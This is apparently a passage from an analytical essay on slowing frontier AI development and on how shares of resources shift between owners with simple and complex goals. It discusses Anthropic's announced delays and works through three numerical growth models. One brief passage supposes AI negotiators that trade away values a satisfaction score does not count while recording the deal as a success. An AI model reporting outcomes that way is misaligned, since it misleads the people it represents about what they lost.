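Amodei admits that a leading company does more to get others to act responsibly, but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that trying to stay in front therefore leads companies to race to superintelligence as well as to be responsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that by Amodei's own account a company in second place can still get others to act more responsibly. This weakens the case for staying in front.

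Pressure from recruits also works best for practices that outsiders can see. A company might publish admirable principles for its AI and still train it mostly with quick, checkable rewards. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

### Trading with other values

Groups that want different things can often both gain from a deal. Suppose an AI that makes paperclips owns a tenth of Earth's land and values a tonne of rock the same wherever it is. People could offer it two tonnes of asteroid for every tonne of Earth. The AI would own more matter and people would be better off, so a rise in the share of resources owned by agents with simple goals is not always a loss.

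Carlsmith points out that the same AI would also join an agreement not to burn galaxies for speed, while a locust would refuse.

Some actors with simple goals have less reason to accept a deal that replaces a gamble with a fixed share. MacAskill argues in *How to Make the Future Better* that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is true for a person or country that would gain little from the last fifth. But if every extra dollar is worth the same to the fund's owner, he would value the two equally. He would prefer the deal only if the contest itself destroyed some of the pie. If it destroyed a tenth, his gamble would be worth 72% of the pie on average, and he should accept any fixed share above that.

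Bargaining can also reward threats. In one of Christiano's examples, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% can't usefully make the same threat. The 99% can announce in advance that they will never give in, but someone might then carry out the threat. Trade would have turned into extortion if more and more payments went to parties that offered only a promise not to cause harm.

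Those with complex values face a further difficulty when AI negotiates for them. An AI that treats "living well" as a satisfaction score will trade away things the score doesn't count, and both sides' AIs will record the deal as a success.

### Buying time

A delay can help only if specification improves relative to capability during the delay. If work on both stopped for a year, everything would happen a year later and the shares would be the same.

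Several companies and many of their employees called for slower progress in 2026. After the July security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

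In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the work on capabilities doesn't stop.

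Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on capabilities, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

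We can apply these delays to the earlier case where fast growth begins in 2030, the gap halves every three years and the simple-goal share ends at 21%. A delay of two and a half days lowers that share by about 0.02 percentage points, 126 days lowers it by about one point, and ten years lowers it to 11%. These figures assume that specification improves at its usual rate throughout the delay. If half of that progress depended on newer AI models, a 126-day delay would lower the share by only about half a point, and if all of it did, the delay would have no effect on the share.

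What people do during a delay can therefore matter more than its length. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment projects. If this shortened the halving time of the gap from 3 years to 2.9, the simple-goal share in the same example would fall by about a third of a point, about fifteen times the effect of a two-and-a-half-day delay. Nobody has measured whether the move will shorten the halving time, and work that helps both owners equally would not shorten it.

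Outsiders can't easily tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic might just be using the time and computing power to finish models it has already pretrained. Another replies that the company is taking several costly steps, including transferring staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns need to be predictable and verifiable across the leading companies, which must use the time for serious preventive controls. A delay has failed if, by its end, capability has risen but slow checks show no improvement.

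A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. If output doubles every year, a six-week delay leaves the company's output about 8% below where it would have been, and if output doubles every month, about 62% below. The companies most willing to pause may be those that care most about complex values. If so, unilateral pauses would shift influence away from those values.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far to slow AI development. Amodei considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. His concern is mainly catastrophe, but narrowing the specification gap may also take years of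 slowdown. A two-year delay cuts the growth penalty by 37% if the gap halves every three years, but by only 13% if it halves every ten.

MacAskill sees some hope for an agreement because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people now in power in both countries. Each country could promise to limit how many power stations it builds a year and watch whether the other does the same. Power stations are much easier to count than improvements in software, so such an agreement would slow the growth of physical industry more than AI research.

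### Keeping the allocation open

Postponing a permanent division of resources gives methods time to improve even if AI development continues. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

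Jefferson's nineteen-year limit on laws may be too long during the AI transition. If output doubled every year, a law would last through nineteen doublings, enough for a constant 10% growth penalty to raise the simple-goal share from 10% to 29%. The larger simple-goal side would then help decide whether to renew the law. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. It would come up for review sooner if AI sped up, but people might have only weeks to think about it.

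If a temporary ban on claiming asteroids expires when people can't agree to renew it, and leaves no rule in place, those who can launch fastest have a reason to block every new agreement. A ban that stays in force until people replace it removes this incentive, but it could become permanent by default.

For space, MacAskill suggests outright bans, a requirement for many countries to approve each claim, or a treaty clause that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. Agreements not to seize space resources would put most of the Sun's energy off limits, which could lower the limit on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. That is about thirty doublings, enough for a constant 10% growth penalty to raise the unpenalized group's share from 10% to 47%. Temporarily closing space would therefore delay much of the penalty's effect.

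If everyone waits, waiting does little harm to the long-run future. Christiano notes that our decisions change the date of space settlement by decades, while the relevant astronomical events take billions of years. People alive now would lose more, since they might never see the benefits.

Some restrictions could be delayed until the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept this easily, since few expect rapid expansion soon. But a space economy that doubled every month would go from 1% to the size of Earth's in about seven months, which leaves little time to enforce anything. The first sign of failure might be a large solar collector, labeled scientific, that nobody was willing to remove. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined his proposals in depth and that many may be misguided or harmful.

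### How much control to accept

Taxes, pauses and bans on claiming space all need someone strong enough to enforce them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like values, but he finds the necessary powers frightening. Enforcers might have to ban the creation of certain kinds of agents and limit reproduction, technology and military power. They would also have to foresee conflicts within their own system, which he compares to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

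People tend to judge such a system by the best version they can imagine, but they may get a totalitarian or merely incompetent one. Even a well-meaning system could act like a guild, protecting its position and preventing anyone from trying something new. Carlsmith also came to regret the word "locust" because it implies a pest. A government could use such a label against anyone who grew faster than it liked.

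MacAskill sees a similar danger in plans where one country or project gets far enough ahead in AI development that it can slow down, because the leader might end up with more power than anyone could check. He prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a leading country that spreads power across several companies. But having more participants also creates more opportunities to block a decision or cheat.

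The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who put the chance of defence-dominance in space at about 80% infers that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. On that rough estimate, a system that stopped the locusts completely but had a 25% chance of becoming a worthless tyranny would be the worse choice. He thinks serious restraint will be necessary if attackers turn out to have the advantage, and he would also want precautions while nobody knows whether they do.

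This favours limited and reversible restraints, such as inspections or a temporary ban on launches, until people know more about conflict in space. They could put off building a permanent enforcement system until then, but only if the inspectors could stop anyone who tried to launch in the meantime.

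## Working through three assessments

Assessments A and B below start with simple-goal actors holding 10% of resources, or odds of 1 to 9 (0.111). Assessment C starts from A's result. The other inputs are invented to show how the steps fit together, and anyone with better numbers can use those instead.

Each assessment needs a growth penalty, a rule for how the penalty changes, and the number of times the simple-goal actors' resources double before shares freeze. To compare that number with a forecast in years, we need to estimate how long a doubling takes. In recent history, a doubling has taken countries about thirty years. In *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), Damon Binder uses American data on 398 industries to estimate how fast an economy could copy its own mines, factories and power stations if AI and robots did all the work. With no other new technology and all output reinvested,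 output would double every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consume part of the output, a doubling would take between 1.2 and 2.2 years. The American economy would first need several years to shift from services towards heavy industry.

At Binder's rates, twenty doublings would take about 15 to 44 years. Many economists expect far slower growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* mentions a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, but objects that this essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Twenty doublings also assume an economy that extends into space, since about thirteen would take all the sunlight that reaches Earth if energy use rose in step with output.

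### A: The gap closes

Suppose the growth penalty is 20% at first and halves every two doublings, and shares freeze after twenty.

1. The log of the odds rises by 0.2 × 2 × (1 − 2^(−20/2)), or 0.3996. With no freeze it would rise by 0.4.
2. The odds therefore grow by a factor of e^0.3996, or 1.49.
3. The new odds are 0.111 × 1.49, or 0.166.
4. The simple-goal share is 0.166/1.166, or 14.2%.

Complex-value holders end up with 85.8% instead of 90%. Half of the rise in the log odds happens in the first two doublings and three quarters in the first four, so the final shares are nearly the same whether they freeze after ten doublings or forty.

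If the economy grows at Binder's rates, a gap that halves every two doublings halves every 18 months to 4.4 years. This assessment is more optimistic than it may look, because at the fast end of his range, specification has to improve quickly just to keep the simple-goal share down to 14%.

### B: The gap stays open

Suppose the penalty stays at 20%. Complex-value holders' resources then double sixteen times while simple-goal actors' resources double twenty times. The ratio of simple-goal to complex-value resources grows by a factor of 2^(0.2 × 20), or 16, from 1/9 to 16/9, which raises the simple-goal share from 10% to 64%. Complex-value holders lose their majority even though they are more than 65,000 times as rich as when they started.

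If shares instead freeze after three doublings, the odds grow only by a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52, and the share ends at 14.4%. That is almost the same as in A, even though nobody has fixed the penalty. Early lock-in can therefore limit the damage from a small, lasting penalty.

It gives no such protection if the gap is widest at the start. Suppose complex-value holders can't trust AI with anything during those three doublings, and their resources don't grow. The odds rise eightfold to 8/9, a share of 47%. The whole economy grows by only 70%, because nine tenths of it didn't grow, so shares could freeze before total output doubles.

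Whether a later freeze would have been better depends on what happens next. If complex-value holders then learned to delegate and caught up by copying, their resources might double ten times while those of simple-goal actors doubled eight times. The ratio of simple-goal to complex-value resources would fall from 8/9 to 2/9, and the simple-goal share would fall to 18%. If the 20% penalty continued instead, a later freeze would be worse.

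A lasting penalty can also come from differences in saving rather than specification. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One saves everything and the other saves half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. The second country has a growth penalty of 50%, which better AI wouldn't remove. Applied to our starting share, this penalty would give savers with simple goals a 24% share after three doublings and 99% after twenty.

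One of Binder's readers doubts that people would want so much growth, and asks who is buying a car every other day. Another answers that arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology can absorb any amount of output. Each may be right about some owners, and those who keep reinvesting will gain on the rest. In *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a 2026 Forethought interview, Binder discusses why competition makes a choice to stop growing unstable.

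### C: Growth speeds up with size

The third assessment starts where A ended, with a simple-goal share of 14.2% and no specification gap. Suppose the two sides stop trading with each other and each group's growth rate is proportional to its size, as in Davidson's equation. Under this equation, one divided by a group's output falls by the same amount for every group in any given period.

If complex-value holders trade as one bloc, they start with 0.858 of the total and simple-goal actors with 0.142. The calculation runs as follows.

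1. One divided by 0.858 is 1.166. By the time the bloc has grown tenfold, this has fallen to 0.117, a drop of 1.049.
2. One divided by 0.142 is 7.035. The same drop takes it to 5.986, so simple-goal actors now have 1/5.986, or 0.167.
3. The bloc has 8.58, so the simple-goal share is 0.167/8.75, or about 2%.

Simple-goal actors have grown by only 18% while the bloc grew tenfold. Even a large specification gap wouldn't have kept them from falling behind, because the bloc would outgrow them at the start unless its growth penalty exceeded 83%.

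Now suppose complex-value holders split into nine equal groups that don't trade with each other, while simple-goal actors stay together. Each group starts with 0.095, whose reciprocal is 10.49. By the time simple-goal actors have grown fiftyfold, to 7.1, their reciprocal has fallen by 6.895. Each group's reciprocal falls by the same amount, to 3.597, so each group then has 1/3.597, or 0.278. The nine groups together have 2.5, which leaves simple-goal actors with 74% of the total.

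Before A began, these ten groups had 10% each. One of them pulls away only because of a specification gap that closed long ago, so a modest one-time advantage can become a compounding one if the other side is divided.

Who wins depends on the size of the largest group. With six equal groups, each would be slightly larger than the simple-goal actors and would slowly outgrow them. With seven, each would be smaller than the simple-goal actors, who would hold 56% of all resources after growing fiftyfold. If one of the nine groups held 20% of all resources and the other eight shared the rest equally, simple-goal actors would be down to 4% by the time that group had grown fiftyfold. If simple-goal actors split in two, each half would be smaller than any of the nine equal groups.

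The 2% and 74% figures are for different dates. Nine small economies grow much more slowly than one large one, so the 74% result takes more than six times as long to reach. By the time a united bloc would have grown tenfold, the divided world has barely changed, and its simple-goal share is 15%.

Both results also depend on how strongly growth rises with size. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate doubles each time output doubles. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* gives a slower historical pattern, in which the growth rate has doubled with about every 1.5 doublings of output, with a marked slowdown in the last fifty years. If the same relation held between groups of different sizes, the 74% would fall to 56% and the 2% would hardly change.

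A stronger reason to doubt this assessment is that simple-goal actors have no reason to accept the 2%. Forethought raises the possibility that American companies could buy up most of the world's physical capital. Simple-goal actors could likewise invest in the bloc's companies and grow with it. If they moved half their money there at the start, they would end up with about 8% of the total, and if they moved all of it, they would keep their 14%. To prevent this, the bloc would have to forbid such investments, which would require knowing which investors had simple goals.

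### Which inputs matter most

The table collects the inputs and results. The last two rows start from A's result.

| Assessment | Starting share | Growth penalty | Shares freeze | Factor by which the odds change | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20%, halving every 2 doublings | After 20 doublings | 1.49 | 14% |
| B | 10% | 20% throughout | After 20 doublings | 16 | 64% |
| B, early freeze | 10% | 20% throughout | After 3 doublings | 1.52 | 14% |
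| B, early freeze and no delegation | 10% | 100% throughout | After 3 doublings | 8 | 47% |
| C, one bloc | 14.2% | None | When the bloc has grown tenfold | 0.12 | 2% |
| C, nine groups | 14.2% | None | When simple-goal actors have grown fiftyfold | 17 | 74% |

Cohesion makes the largest difference, but only in a world of separate economies. We can compare the other inputs by changing one at a time in A and keeping the rest fixed.

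| Change to A | Final share |
|---|---|
| No change | 14.2% |
| Shares freeze after 10 doublings | 14.1% |
| A tenth of the initial penalty never closes | 17.4% |
| The penalty halves every 4 doublings | 19.4% |
| The penalty starts at 40% | 19.8% |
| Simple-goal actors start with 20% | 27.2% |
| The penalty never closes | 64.0% |

Doubling the initial penalty matters about as much as doubling its halving time, because the limit depends on the product of the two. Measuring the initial penalty carefully is therefore not enough if the forecaster only guesses how fast it shrinks. Whether the penalty shrinks at all matters most. The date when shares freeze hardly matters while the penalty is shrinking, but it matters a great deal once the penalty stops shrinking. In B, the share is 31% if shares freeze after ten doublings and 97% if they freeze after forty.

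### Common errors

- Counting years instead of doublings. Suppose a 20% penalty halves every four years. At the twentieth century's pace of about fifteen years per doubling, twenty doublings would raise the simple-goal share from 10% to 10.5%. If resources doubled every nine months, the same number of doublings would raise it to 23%.
- Counting the wrong doublings. In B, simple-goal actors' resources double twenty times, but the whole economy doubles only about seventeen times. If it were the economy that doubled twenty times, the simple-goal share would be 73% instead of 64%.
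- Treating a closed gap as a restored share. In A, the penalty has fallen to 0.02% by the end, and the simple-goal share is still 14.2%. To bring it back to 10%, complex-value holders would need an advantage of their own. If simple-goal actors had the 20% penalty instead, this would take almost three doublings of complex-value holders' resources.
- Applying a model of countries to groups that share a market. If both sides own shares in the same factories and earn the same return, the simple-goal share in C stays at 14.2%, however fast the economy grows and however divided the complex-value holders are.

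### What would move a forecaster from one case to another

The shares are a poor guide at first. After four doublings, the simple-goal share is 13% in A and 16% in B, a difference that a stock market boom could easily hide. The growth penalty is much more informative, because by then it is 5% in A and still 20% in B. The best observation is therefore the two kinds of owners' investment returns, after the cost of supervision but before personal spending. If complex-value holders' returns are still a fifth lower after four doublings, a forecaster should move from A to B. If their returns have caught up but their fortunes still grow more slowly, the cause is spending, and work on specification won't help.

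Few forecasters will be certain of either case. Someone who gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% should expect a share of about 29% on average, and each ten percentage points of probability moved from A to B adds about five points to that share. Because this average describes neither outcome, it is more useful to report the two probabilities.

The share of their wealth that complex-value holders let AI manage is an earlier warning sign for the version of B without delegation. If they hand over almost nothing in the first years of fast growth while simple-goal actors hand over nearly everything, the 47% case is already under way.

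C would gain support if large owners earned higher returns than small owners with the same goal and the same AI after the specification gap had closed, because size itself would then have begun to matter. Results as extreme as 2% or 74% would also require trade and investment between the groups to break down. As long as a small fund can buy the same chips, robots and shares as a large one, at the same price, A remains the better model.
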